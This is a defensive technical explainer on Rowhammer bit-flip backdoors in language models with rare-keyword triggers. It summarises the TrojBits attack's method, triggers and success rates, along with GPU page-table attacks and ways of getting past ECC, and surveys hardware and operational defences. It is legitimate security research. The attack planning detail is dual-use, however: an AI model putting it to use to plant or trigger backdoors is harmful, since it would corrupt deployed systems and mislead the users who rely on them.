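# Defending language models against backdoors planted by memory bit flips, and detecting rare-keyword triggers

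## How flipped memory bits can plant a backdoor with a keyword trigger

A language model's weights are numbers that determine which label it gives to a text or which words it writes next. While the model is in use, the machine stores each weight in memory as a string of bits. A bit flip occurs when one of these bits changes from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, without any program having written the change. Ageing or faulty hardware causes some flips by accident, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. Since about 2020, security researchers have argued that a small number of flips in well-chosen weights can give a neural network a backdoor.

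A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model. When a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, the model gives the output that the attacker chose; on all other inputs it behaves as before. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a speaker's voice, traces the idea to work by Geigel in 2013, which hid a malicious payload in the weights of a neural network. Others applied the idea to text classifiers around 2020 and later to large language models. In some recent work, the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, or a set of short strings scattered through a conversation. The simplest trigger is a rare word or letter group such as "cf", which ordinary users almost never type and which the attacker can insert into a text.

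In a bit-flip backdoor, the attacker changes the model's weights in memory while the model is serving users, without altering the training data or the model file. To judge a defence against this, readers need to know something about how memory fails and how a model looks up words.

### Why memory can be disturbed

Computers and graphics processors use DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) as their main working memory. It stores each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells, generally every 64 milliseconds (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021, *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*). A cell that loses too much charge between refreshes reads back as the wrong bit.

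In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can flip bits in memory through the Rowhammer effect. Reading a cell activates its whole row, and activating one row repeatedly and rapidly makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge faster. *PVAC* (2026), a design for protecting memory against Rowhammer, uses the standard names: the rows under repeated access are aggressor rows, and the disturbed neighbours are victim rows. No bit flips below a certain number of activations. *PRACtical* (2025) reports that this threshold has fallen from about 140,000 activations for early DDR3 memory to as low as 4,800 for LPDDR4, a later type for mobile devices. The likely reason is that manufacturers pack more cells into the same area with each generation, and *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) treats the effect as a consequence of this increase in density.

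The attacker's program runs under an ordinary user account and reads its own data over and over, which flips bits in adjacent memory rows that belong to someone else. Access controls do not prevent this, because the program makes only permitted accesses and never writes to the victim's memory.

The attacker cannot flip any bit at will. Tol and colleagues hammered a 128-megabyte stretch of memory and found 381,962 cells that flipped, about 0.036 per cent of the total. Each weak cell tends to flip in only one direction. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBBIN* that the pattern of weak cells also differs between chips, even those of the same type from the same maker. An attacker therefore has to map the weak cells of the target machine first, which took Tol and colleagues 94 minutes for 128 megabytes, and then get the right part of the model loaded into them.

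The difficulty of that matching depends mostly on how many flips must fall in the same page of memory. Operating systems allocate memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, or 32,768 bits. Suppose a page has *f* weak cells scattered at random among its *S* bits, and the attacker needs *k* particular bits in one page to flip. The chance that a given page has weak cells in all *k* positions is roughly (*f*/*S*)^*k*, and the chance that at least one of *N* pages does is 1 − (1 − (*f*/*S*)^*k*)^*N*. Tol and colleagues set *f* at 34 and *N* at 32,768, the number of pages in their 128 megabytes. The chance is then close to 1 for one flip, about 0.03 for two flips in the same page, and about 0.00003 for three.

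The figure of 34 matches the count in one page that the paper describes, but the average over the whole stretch is about 12, so the estimate favours the attacker for that module. Across the 20 chips in the paper's comparison, the average ranged from about one weak cell per page to about 109. Even so, one flip per page is realistic, and a dense cluster of exact flips is very unlikely.

Hammering also flips weak cells that the attacker did not want to flip. Roy and colleagues call these collateral flips and regard them as the main reason earlier attacks that looked good in simulation behave unpredictably on hardware. Their own attack accounts from the start for all the flips a page will produce.

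### From a flipped bit to a changed weight

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, and XLNet, released in 2019, has about 32,000. A component called a tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens. It usually keeps a common word whole and splits an unusual one into pieces. For example, BERT's tokeniser splits the name "Mnassar" into "mn", "ass" and "ar".

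Each token has its own row in the embedding table, and this row is the model's first representation of the token. In BERT-base, each row holds 768 numbers. The model reads only the rows for tokens in the input, and all later computation starts from those rows.

To save memory, operators often quantise the weights, which means storing each one in few bits. A common choice is an 8-bit integer multiplied by a scale factor that many weights share. Roy and colleagues give the rule for turning the eight bits, b₇ down to b₀, back into a weight, with Δ as the scale factor:

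weight = (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀) × Δ

The integer 5 is 00000101 in binary and, with a scale factor of 0.01, represents a weight of 0.05. If the top bit flips, the memory holds 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, and the weight becomes −1.23. The flip changes the weight's sign and makes its magnitude about 25 times larger. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change the integer from 5 to 4 and the weight from 0.05 to 0.04, which would hardly affect the model. An attacker who can flip only a few bits will therefore target the high-order ones.

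The 8-bit format limits the damage a flip can do, because the integer always stays between −128 and 127. Floating-point formats have no such limit. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) explain in *TFL* that flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight can turn it into infinity. This tends to crash the model or ruin its output, which doesn't help an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

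### The TrojBits attack

The closest study of a keyword backdoor planted by bit flips is *TrojBits* (Al Ghanim, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023), which attacked BERT and XLNet models fine-tuned on three classification tasks. The tasks were judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST2), detecting offensive language (OffensEval), and assigning news items to one of four topics (AG's News). The triggers came from a short list of letter groups that are rare in ordinary text: "cf", "mn", "mb" and "bb". A trigger was meant to make the model classify a negative sentence as positive, an offensive one as harmless, and a world news item as sport.

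The attack assumes that the victim downloads a public model, trains it further on a task, quantises the embedding table to 8 bits and runs the model on a cloud provider's machine. The attacker rents space on the same machine and knows the model's design, weights and task, but not the victim's training data. The attacker trains a copy of the model on similar data, adjusting only the triggers' embedding rows, until the copy gives the target class whenever a trigger appears. The next stage confines the changes to blocks of 64 neighbouring weights, and the last stage drops changes that need many low-order bits. The bits that still differ from the original are the ones the attacker would have to flip in the victim's memory.

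Rare words also suit this plan because further training barely changes the rows for words that do not occur in the training text. The attacker can therefore predict what those rows contain on the victim's machine without seeing them.

| Model and task | Trigger words | Weights changed | Bits flipped | Attack success | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST2 | 1 | 64 | 141 | 94.63% | 92.43% |
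| BERT, OffensEval | 3 | 192 | 504 | 95% | 84.88% |
| BERT, AG's News | 2 | 128 | 429 | 94.78% | 92.7% |
| XLNet, AG's News | 1 | 64 | 90 | 100% | 92.7% |
| XLNet large, SST2 | 2 | 128 | 233 | 100% | 94.7% |

Attack success is the share of texts from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class when they contain the trigger. The unmodified classifiers already assigned 2 to 8 per cent of these texts to the target class through ordinary error, so nearly all of the effect comes from the changed weights.

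The attack can use fewer flips, but its success rate may fall. On SST2, BERT still reached 90.65 per cent with 100 flips. On AG's News, XLNet stayed at 100 per cent with 68 flips but fell to 85.82 per cent with 64. In these smaller attacks, the search program picked the bits to fit the lower budget. The paper gives no figures for an attack that loses some of its planned flips at random, so these results don't quite show that a defence which blocks a few flips achieves little.

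For OffensEval and AG's News, the researchers also inserted the same trigger several times into each text to give it enough influence relative to the surrounding words. The 100 per cent result for XLNet on AG's News comes from this setting. Several stray copies of "cf" are easier to spot than one, though the researchers note that a trigger can hide inside a name or an abbreviation, as "mn" does in "Mnassar".

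The attack's success depended partly on the trigger word. On AG's News, "bb" worked well, but "cf" did not reach an acceptable success rate. On OffensEval, when the aim was to make offensive text pass as harmless, the backdoor took effect faster with the name "mohammad" than with any of the artificial letter groups, possibly because of biases in the data. Defenders therefore can't assume that the trigger will come from a known list of odd strings.

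The column for clean accuracy shows no drop at all, although a backdoor normally lowers performance at least a little. The model looks up the trigger's row only when the trigger appears in the input. Without the trigger, every number it computes is the same as before the flips, so no test on ordinary text will show a difference. Al Ghanim and colleagues compare their method with TrojText, an earlier attack whose trigger is a sentence structure. Any sentence structure involves weights that clean text also uses, and TrojText lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SST2 from 92.25 to 89.81 per cent and XLNet's on AG's News from 93.82 to 87.11 per cent.

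Even a rare trigger can appear by accident. A text that mentions Mr Mnassar, or Minnesota by its postal code, contains "mn" and may set off the backdoor for an innocent user. The guarantee holds for classifiers, which use the table only to read their input, but some text-writing models also use it to score candidates for the next word. In those models, a changed row would shift the trigger word's score at every step, which could slightly change behaviour on clean text. This last point is an inference from how the models work, not an experimental finding.

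### How strong the evidence is

*TrojBits* has considerable limits. BERT and XLNet are small by present standards (the abstract gives 116 million weights) and classify text rather than generate it. The attack assumes complete knowledge of the model. Most important for a defender, the paper reports no bit flips in real memory. It computes which bits would have to change and measures a model with those changes made.

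Comparing the figures in two papers suggests that *TrojBits*, as published, could not run on the memory that Tol and colleagues tested, though neither paper draws this conclusion. Al Ghanim and colleagues present the compact block of 64 weights as a step towards practicality, because it matches the 64 bytes that a processor moves between cache and memory at a time. But 64 bytes are 512 bits, and the attack on SST2 needs to flip 141 of them, more than a quarter. At the rate of weak cells that Tol and colleagues measured, a block of that size would contain on average about 0.2 cells that can flip at all, and fewer than two on the most vulnerable chip in their comparison.

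A keyword attacker seems to face a tradeoff between making the flips feasible and keeping the backdoor hidden, at least with the memory and methods described so far. A memory page of BERT's 8-bit embedding table holds the rows of about five tokens, so a backdoor confined to one trigger's row needs all its flips within one or two pages, where Rowhammer is least able to produce them. Spreading the flips over many pages solves this physical problem, but the changed weights are then also used when the model processes clean inputs, so the backdoor is no longer perfectly hidden. Denser memory or better hammering could ease the tradeoff.

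Attacks that allow for this spreading have worked against image classifiers on real hardware. Tol and colleagues used Rowhammer to plant a backdoor in ResNet-20, a small ten-class image classifier, while it sat in memory. Flipping ten of 2.2 million bits gave an attack success rate above 90 per cent. Roy and colleagues reached a success rate close to 90 per cent on three DDR4 chips while keeping clean accuracy above 83 per cent. Most recently, *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) reported an average success rate of 88.9 per cent over six configurations on a computer whose central processor and built-in graphics unit share one memory. The attacker in that study could also pause the victim's program at chosen moments, which an ordinary account normally cannot do to another user's programs.

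Researchers have also applied bit-flip attacks to generative models. Guo and colleagues used 3 to 14 flips to make models with 8 to 14 billion weights give chosen false answers to two fixed questions. They describe inducing the flips by Rowhammer on a machine with DDR3 memory, but report no separate results for that step. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used keyword triggers, but assumed that the attacker can flip any selected bit. In a preprint, *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) claim that one flip can make a model fail broadly or produce harmful text. Such a strong claim needs independent confirmation, and neither effect is a backdoor triggered by a keyword.

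Al Ghanim and colleagues used a rare keyword to trigger a backdoor in a language model, but they did not flip bits in memory. The attacks on image classifiers did flip bits in memory, without a keyword trigger. It seems prudent to plan for an attack that combines the two, but wrong to describe it as something that has already happened.

### How this differs from a backdoor planted in training

Most of what defenders know about backdoors concerns attacks that don't flip bits in memory. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data and the model learns to misbehave when its input contains the trigger words or phrases from those examples. Other attackers tamper with a model and then publish it for people to download. In both cases the backdoor is part of the finished model, so every copy has it and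 it survives a restart. Anyone who inspects the training data or tests the model file before using it has at least a chance of finding the backdoor.

The same inspection won't find a bit-flip backdoor, because the training data and the model file are both clean. The attacker changes the model later, in the memory of one machine, and Tol and colleagues note that the change lasts until the program unloads the model. An operator who scans the stored file after an incident will therefore find nothing wrong, even though the model in memory was altered. Roy and colleagues go as far as to say that such attacks leave no forensic traces.

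The altered bits can no longer be inspected once the model has left memory, but while the backdoor is active, a defender can check for them by comparing the weights in memory with those in the original file. This comparison gives a definite answer about whether the weights have changed. A victim of poisoned training data has no clean version of the model to compare against, and so has to judge whether its behavior is odd.

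The attacker's requirements also differ. Poisoning needs access to a training pipeline and the computing power to test the result. Al Ghanim and colleagues observe that a bit-flip attack may need only a few batches of test data. However, the attacker has to get close to the victim's hardware and can make only the few changes that hardware allows.

### What the attacker needs

A bit-flip backdoor with a keyword trigger works only if all of the following conditions hold. Each defence is meant to remove one of them.

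1. Shared memory. The attacker's program has to run on the machine that serves the model, with its own data in memory rows next to the weights. An ordinary user account is enough. An operator who lets no stranger's code onto that machine, or keeps it away from the neighbouring rows, removes this condition.

2. Flips at the right places. Weak cells must lie under the target bits and flip in the right direction, without too many collateral flips elsewhere. Memory that refreshes threatened rows in time, or corrects wrong bits when it reads them, works against this.

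3. An unnoticed change. The altered weights have to stay in memory from the moment of the flips until the trigger arrives, which may be hours or weeks. A comparison with a trusted copy in the meantime exposes them.

4. A model that yields to few flips. The attacker must know the weights well enough to plan the change, and the planned change must be small enough for the memory to deliver. Operators can alter the model so that the plan no longer fits or each flip does less; Al Ghanim and colleagues' own mitigation, which replaces the rows of rare words in advance, is of this sort.

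5. An input that carries the trigger. The backdoor does nothing until someone sends the word, in some cases several times in one text. A filter that removes or flags rare tokens before the model reads them can leave the altered weights in place and still keep the attacker from using them.

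## Limiting who can cause bit flips and where they land

An attacker cannot plant a bit-flip backdoor if their program cannot access memory near the model's weights, or if hammering that memory flips no useful bits. Memory and processor makers work on preventing the flips. Operators can rarely change how their chips behave, but they can choose who shares a machine with the model and, with some effort, where in memory its weights are stored.

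### What memory chips and controllers do against Rowhammer

The main hardware defences are designed to find the rows that an attacker is hammering and refresh their neighbours before any bits flip. The designs differ mainly in how completely they count row activations.

Target row refresh (TRR), which makers introduced with DDR4 memory, tracks only a few rows. Hu, Brown and colleagues describe two common versions in *GDDRHammer*. One counts activations for about 16 rows in each bank (a large block of rows that the chip operates as a unit). The other samples recent accesses at intervals. When a tracked row passes a threshold, the chip refreshes its neighbours alongside an ordinary refresh. TRR adds little overhead and needs no help from the processor. However, an attacker can overwhelm the tracker by activating enough decoy rows, so that it misses the rows actually used to cause flips. *TRRespass*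 (2020) used this weakness to flip bits in 13 of 42 DDR4 modules, including some from each of the three major makers. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) worked out how the secret trackers operate and reported flips on 45 modules.

DDR5 has proved harder to hammer. *ρHammer* (2025) found no effective hammering pattern for its DDR5 modules and credited newer protections such as refresh management. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) report that the chips resisted even without refresh management commands, because they had a better built-in TRR with far fewer blind spots. The Phoenix attack has to stay synchronized with thousands of refresh operations, and it corrects itself when it misses one. It flipped bits on all 15 modules tested, all from SK Hynix, and took over an ordinary DDR5 desktop in as little as 109 seconds. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack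 Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports the researchers' sensible warning that buyers should not assume other makers' modules are safe, though the study did not test any.

Refresh management (RFM) gives the chip more time for protective refreshes. The memory controller, the part of the processor that sends commands to memory, counts activations per bank. When the count reaches a limit, the controller must send an RFM command or an ordinary refresh before making further activations in that bank. The chip uses the extra time to refresh rows selected by its own logic. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, includes RFM in its standards for DDR5, GDDR6 (memory for graphics cards) and HBM3 (stacked memory for server accelerators).

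Hu and colleagues cite two studies that found that processors with DDR5 do not send RFM commands, even though the standard includes them. It is less clear whether graphics cards use RFM. The same paper recommends it for future graphics memory, but *Not so Refreshing* describes attacks that extract information through RFM on graphics memory, which suggests that some cards already use it. RFM also relies on the memory chip to work out which rows are in danger, and Cojocar and Leong (2026) point out in *Rowhammer*, an overview from Intel, that the chip may lack the resources to do this.

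Per-row activation counting (PRAC) gives every row its own counter inside the memory chip. When a row's count reaches a threshold, the chip signals the controller to hold back traffic and issue an RFM command, and then refreshes the neighbours. Decoys no longer help an attacker, because the chip counts activations of every row. An attacker can still try to bring many rows close to the threshold together, so that more victims need a refresh than the chip can handle at once. Designers have to set the threshold low enough to allow for this, which reduces performance. Updating the counters also lengthens memory timings.

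Marazzi and colleagues say future devices must have a principled defence of this kind, but few operators can get one yet. According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, current DDR5 systems lack PRAC, but upcoming versions of DDR5 and LPDDR6 are due to support it. In July 2026 Cojocar and Leong still listed PRAC as an optional feature of DDR5. A buyer therefore has to ask whether the module has the counters and the controller supports them. The DDR5 standard includes an optional test mode for checking that the counters work.

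Some Intel processors have a defence in the memory controller, called pseudo-TRR, which refreshes rows likely to suffer bit flips. The controller needs to know which rows are physically next to each other, but chips often scramble their row numbers or replace defective rows with spares, so it may refresh the wrong row. *ρHammer* describes an option named "Rowhammer Prevention" in the firmware settings of one Intel desktop board, apparently for this feature, and predicts that it will hinder the paper's own attack.

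For memory modules already in service, the practical remedy is to refresh the memory more often. Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix on the researchers' test systems, but SecurityWeek reports that it reduced performance by 8.4 per cent. AMD also released firmware updates for desktop and laptop machines. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that nobody can update memory chips already in use, so they will remain vulnerable for many years.

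Graphics memory probably matters more than main memory for language models, since operators usually run the larger ones on graphics processors (GPUs). *GPUHammer* (2025), which presented the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, notes that NVIDIA uses GDDR memory in both consumer and server cards but HBM only in server cards. Hu and colleagues later flipped bits on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, which have GDDR6, but on none of eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, which the paper lists as having GDDR6X. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a question-and-answer page about these attacks, reports no demonstrated vulnerability in A100 and H100 accelerators and suggests that error correction inside the chips hides single flips.

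| Memory | Protection in practice | Flips on record |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4 | TRR | 13 of 42 modules in one study, 45 modules in another |
| DDR5 | Improved TRR; RFM standardised but unused by processors; PRAC optional | 15 of 15 SK Hynix modules |
| GDDR6 | A form of TRR; use of RFM unclear | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards |
| GDDR6X | Proprietary | None on 8 RTX 6000 Ada cards |
| HBM2 and HBM3 | Error correction in the chip; RFM in the HBM3 standard | None shown on A100 or H100 |
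| LPDDR6 | PRAC planned | No results yet |

Failed attempts to flip bits are weaker evidence than successful ones. *ρHammer* found no working pattern for its DDR5 modules, but the Phoenix attack flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules its team tested. Until PRAC arrives, these mechanisms make useful flips rarer but don't rule them out.

### Keeping other people's programs off the machine

Tol and colleagues say Rowhammer requires only that the attacker and victim share a vulnerable memory chip. An operator can prevent this sharing by running the model on a dedicated machine, which works for any memory type and any hammering pattern, including patterns not yet discovered.

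Reserving a GPU for one tenant lowers utilisation, especially for small models. A large model that fills several GPUs leaves little room for another tenant, but a BERT classifier with 116 million weights takes up only about 1 per cent of a 48-gigabyte card's memory, even at 32 bits per weight. Small classifiers are also the models for which researchers have designed the keyword attack. The operator could recover much of the lost utilisation by running several of its own models on one machine.

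Exclusive use has to cover more than rented virtual machines. Tol and colleagues list earlier attacks that hammered memory through JavaScript in a browser and through network packets. By the same reasoning, a service gives up exclusive use if it runs customers' uploaded code, or code the model wrote for them, on the serving machine. Someone who only sends prompts seems to have far too little control over memory accesses to hammer anything, though this inference is untested.

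Where tenants must share memory, the system can leave unused guard rows between their data. *SLasH-DSA* (2025) reports that guard rows stop some attacks but use a lot of memory and greatly reduce performance, and that attackers can bypass them by hammering rows further away. Guard rows are harder to place in graphics memory. On the A6000 cards, most flips came from aggressor rows one to five addresses away, but some came from rows 15 away, because the order of addresses does not match the physical layout. Guard rows placed by address alone could therefore leave an attacker's row physically next to the weights.

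### Switching off memory deduplication

An attacker who has found the weak cells must still get the right weights stored in them, and memory deduplication can help the attacker do this. Some operating systems and virtual machine hypervisors save space by keeping one physical copy of pages with identical contents and sharing it among all their owners. If an owner writes to the shared page, the system first makes a private copy. A Rowhammer flip is not a write, so the system makes no copy and every owner reads the altered page.

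The TrojBits attack relies on this merging. An attacker who can produce a page that matches one of the victim's bit for bit may influence which physical page the two end up sharing. Producing a match is normally infeasible because the victim's further training changes the weights in ways that depend on private data. But training barely changes the rare-word rows, and rounding to 8 bits can erase those small changes, leaving the rows identical to those in the public model.

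The match is still fragile. A page holds the rows of about five BERT tokens, and one commonly used word among them would probably break the match, as would a different scale factor. But these are inferences from the format, and an operator shouldn't rely on them when the remedy is so simple.

Turning off deduplication blocks this route but gives up the memory savings, which are unlikely to be large on a machine that serves one model. It does not stop an attacker who can steer placement another way. Roy and colleagues, for example, relied on Linux handing out recently released pages first. It also does not affect weights in a graphics card's own memory, because this kind of deduplication works on the host's main memory.

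### Making the placement of weights unpredictable

Roy and colleagues' ROBBIN experiments show how much bit-flip attacks depend on the individual memory chip. They used the same hammering method on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules from different makers and found weak cells in 7.1, 36.7 and 60.9 per cent of the pages. They then tested all three with OneFlip, an earlier attack designed to change a single bit of a model with 32-bit weights. The results below are for VGG-16, an image classifier whose accuracy was 93.34 per cent before the attack.

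| Module | Pages with weak cells | OneFlip: attack success | OneFlip: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

OneFlip lost accuracy because hammering also flipped bits that the plan had ignored. An operator would probably notice a classifier whose accuracy had dropped from 93 to 52 per cent. ROBBIN, which plans around each module's full set of flips, kept attack success above 90 per cent and clean accuracy above 85 per cent on all three. ROBBIN's inventors ran the comparison, so it may overstate their method's advantage, but some advantage is plausible. Differences between chips defeat an attack designed without regard to the hardware, but an attacker who has profiled the actual module and can steer the weights onto chosen pages can still succeed.

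A defender can use the same profile to keep model weights off pages with known weak cells, as Roy and colleagues propose. When they tried this for ResNet-20 on the Micron module, clean accuracy returned to 91 per cent, and attack success fell from 95 to 62 per cent with 8-bit weights and from 90 to 49 per cent with 32-bit weights. The remaining success came from the trigger alone, a conspicuous image patch that fools even an unmodified classifier. A rare word has much less effect by itself, so this defence should reduce a keyword backdoor's success rate to about the ordinary error rate, though nobody seems to have tested this.

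This defence prevents the weights from using 7.1 to 60.9 per cent of pages on these modules, although other data could still go there. ROBBIN never needed more than 130 pages, so avoiding only the worst pages may give much of the benefit. The defence also needs a complete profile of the weak cells. Roy and colleagues hammered four rows at a time and mention that patterns with 7 or 15 rows produce more flips per page, so a defender who profiles with the four-row pattern would miss some weak cells. They leave attackers who adapt to the defence for later work.

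Random placement needs no profile. With the 34 weak cells per page that Tol and colleagues assume, the chance that a randomly chosen page has a weak cell at one particular bit is 34/32,768, or about one in a thousand. An attack like theirs on ResNet-20 needs ten such matches on ten different pages, which will not happen by chance. But ordinary allocation is not random, as the Linux example shows, and an attacker may be able to discover the placement afterwards. Tol and colleagues used timing differences to identify which of their own addresses were physically adjacent. The machine's provider would have to build the randomisation into its allocator, because a customer who rents a virtual machine does not control physical addresses.

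Encrypting memory might also hinder a backdoor that needs exact values, since one flipped bit of encrypted data typically turns a whole block into garbage on decryption. However, Google judges that encryption without a cryptographic integrity check offers no valuable defence against Rowhammer in general.

### Page-table attacks on graphics cards

The measures that make precise flips rare are designed for attackers who change weights by hammering them directly. Three attacks on graphics cards, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, instead flip bits in the tables that control access to memory (The Hacker News, 2026).

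A program on a GPU uses virtual addresses, which page tables translate into physical addresses. The card keeps these tables in the same GDDR6 memory as everything else. If a bit flip changes the physical address in a table entry, the attacker's program reads and writes the wrong page. In GDDRHammer, that page holds another of the program's own page tables, so the program can edit its translations with ordinary writes and reach any location in the card's memory, including another user's data.

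Once Hu and colleagues had found a suitable flip, the attack took 63.2 seconds on average over 100 runs. Finding one takes longer, because they found an average of 4.65 new flips per hour across the vulnerable cards and 9.2 per cent of flips were exploitable. If that share holds for every card, an attacker would need a little over two hours of searching on an average card and about nine on the most resistant one, so a tenant who rents a shared card for a day would have enough time.

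GeForge attacks the page directory, one level above the page tables. It induced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000, according to Tom's Hardware. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also corrupts page tables, then takes over the host computer.

The TrojBits attack on BERT needs 141 flips within 64 bytes, far more than Rowhammer can produce there. But an attacker who uses one suitable flip in a page table to gain free access to the card's memory can write those 64 bytes directly. The attacker then no longer has to choose between a feasible attack and a hidden one, and defences that assume only a few bits will change no longer protect the model. Applying these page-table attacks to a keyword backdoor is an inference, though a small one.

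Exclusive use of the card still works, because all three attacks start with a program running on it. Hu and colleagues also suggest keeping page tables physically apart from user data and randomising the GPU's memory allocator. The allocator's predictable order helped them place a page table on a weak cell. They did not test either idea, and the separation would have to follow the physical row layout, which they have only partly worked out.

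### What the IOMMU stops

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) sits between a computer's devices and its main memory, and blocks each device from accessing pages that the operating system has not opened to it. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the final step of the GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks, from the card into the host's memory, works only if the IOMMU is switched off, which is the default firmware setting. Without an active IOMMU, reserving a card for one tenant in a shared computer may not be enough, because a tenant on a neighbouring card could reach the host this way.

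GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU switched on. The attacker uses control of the GPU's memory to exploit bugs in NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the host with high privileges. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes the result as full control of the system. Fixing those bugs would close this path but would not prevent the bit flips.

Even a perfect IOMMU would not protect weights in the card's own memory, because an attacker can rewrite them without touching the host. Switching it on is still worthwhile because it protects the host's copy of the model file, and any program there that checks the weights, from the simpler attacks. NVIDIA told Hu and colleagues that it recommends switching on error correction for cards that tenants must share.

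## Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits alongside the data and uses them, when a program reads the data, to repair wrong bits or at least report them. It does not prevent the flips themselves. No published attack got past ECC on a graphics card until August 2026, when GPUThor caused so many flips that a few got past it. Whether ECC stops a keyword backdoor depends largely on how the attacker's flips are distributed, because each set of check bits can repair only one wrong bit.

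### How the check bits work

The usual scheme is SEC-DED, which stands for single error correction, double error detection. A miniature version protects four data bits with four check bits. Suppose the data bits are 1011. The memory controller puts them at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit code word. It then sets the check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

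- group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Position 8 holds the last check bit, which makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. For the data 1011, the stored word is 01100110.

Each of the first seven positions belongs to a different combination of groups whose numbers add up to the position. Position 6, for example, belongs to groups 2 and 4. If that bit flips, groups 2 and 4 each have an odd number of 1s at the next read, and adding 2 and 4 gives the position to repair.

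| Positions flipped | Word as read | Odd groups | Whole word | What the controller does | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Even | Accepts the word | 1011 |
| 6 | 01100010 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 6 back | 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 01000010 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error | None |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 01000000 | 2 | Odd | Flips position 2, reports a corrected error | 0000 |

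After two flips, some groups are odd but the whole word is even. A single flip cannot cause this, so the controller can detect the error but not locate it. Three flips make the whole word odd, as one flip does, so the controller treats them as a single error. It flips position 2, which was correct, and returns 0000 as good data. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Every triple flip in the miniature code ends this way. With longer codes, the controller reports some triple flips as uncorrectable and miscorrects the rest.

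Server memory usually protects 64 data bits with eight check bits. Checking *r* parity groups can produce 2^*r* different results. The code needs one result for "no error" and one for each bit position, so *k* data bits require 2^*r* ≥ *k* + *r* + 1. For 64 data bits, the smallest *r* that works is seven, and the whole-word check brings the total to eight check bits. The total for 128 data bits is nine.

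### Where the correction happens

With system-level ECC, the memory controller in the processor or graphics chip computes check bits when it writes data and tests them when it reads the data back. It can count the errors and report them to the operator. With on-die ECC, the memory chip itself checks the data and corrects it before sending it out, which hides isolated flips from both the operator and the attacker. On-die ECC doesn't stop a determined attack, as the Phoenix attack showed by flipping bits on DDR5 modules that have it.

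Chipkill, which IBM developed for servers in the 1990s, is a stronger kind of system-level ECC. It can return the right data even if one whole memory chip fails, so it also corrects several flips in a code word if they all lie in the same chip. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) suggest it for future graphics cards but expect it to require extra storage and bandwidth.

| Memory | System-level ECC | On-die ECC |
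|---|---|---|
| DDR4 in servers | SEC-DED or chipkill, with ECC modules | Not standard |
| DDR5 in servers | SEC-DED or chipkill, with ECC modules | Yes |
| GDDR6 on RTX A4000 to A6000 | SEC-DED, optional | None reported |
| HBM2e on A100 | SEC-DED | Reports differ |
| HBM3 on H100 | SEC-DED | Yes |
| GDDR7 and HBM3e on Blackwell cards | SEC-DED | Yes |

According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, on-die ECC switches on automatically on the Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it. System-level ECC on older workstation cards is a setting that someone has to check.

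NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code its graphics cards use. Lin and colleagues inferred its layout by hammering an RTX A6000 with ECC on. The card sometimes corrected two flips in the same 32 bytes, which a single SEC-DED code word could not do. They concluded that two code words protect each 32 bytes of data, each with 16 bytes of data and one byte of check bits.

A full SEC-DED code needs nine check bits for 16 bytes (128 bits), but one byte provides only eight. Either the layout differs slightly from the inferred one, or the card misses some double flips. This conclusion rests on arithmetic alone, and no published test seems to settle it. The safe assumption for a defender is that a card corrects one flip in 16 bytes and usually, but perhaps not always, detects two.

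### Attacks on memory with ECC

Attackers first got past ECC on servers, with ECCploit on DDR3 modules in 2019 (Lucian Cojocar and colleagues) and ECC.fail on DDR4 servers in 2025 (Nureddin Kamadan and colleagues). Both attacks relied on reads taking measurably longer when the controller has to correct a bit. This delay lets an attacker find weak cells one at a time, even though the data comes back correct, so ECC slows the search but does not prevent it. The attacker can look for code words with several weak cells and avoid flipping two of them together until the whole combination is known, because a double flip would raise an alarm.

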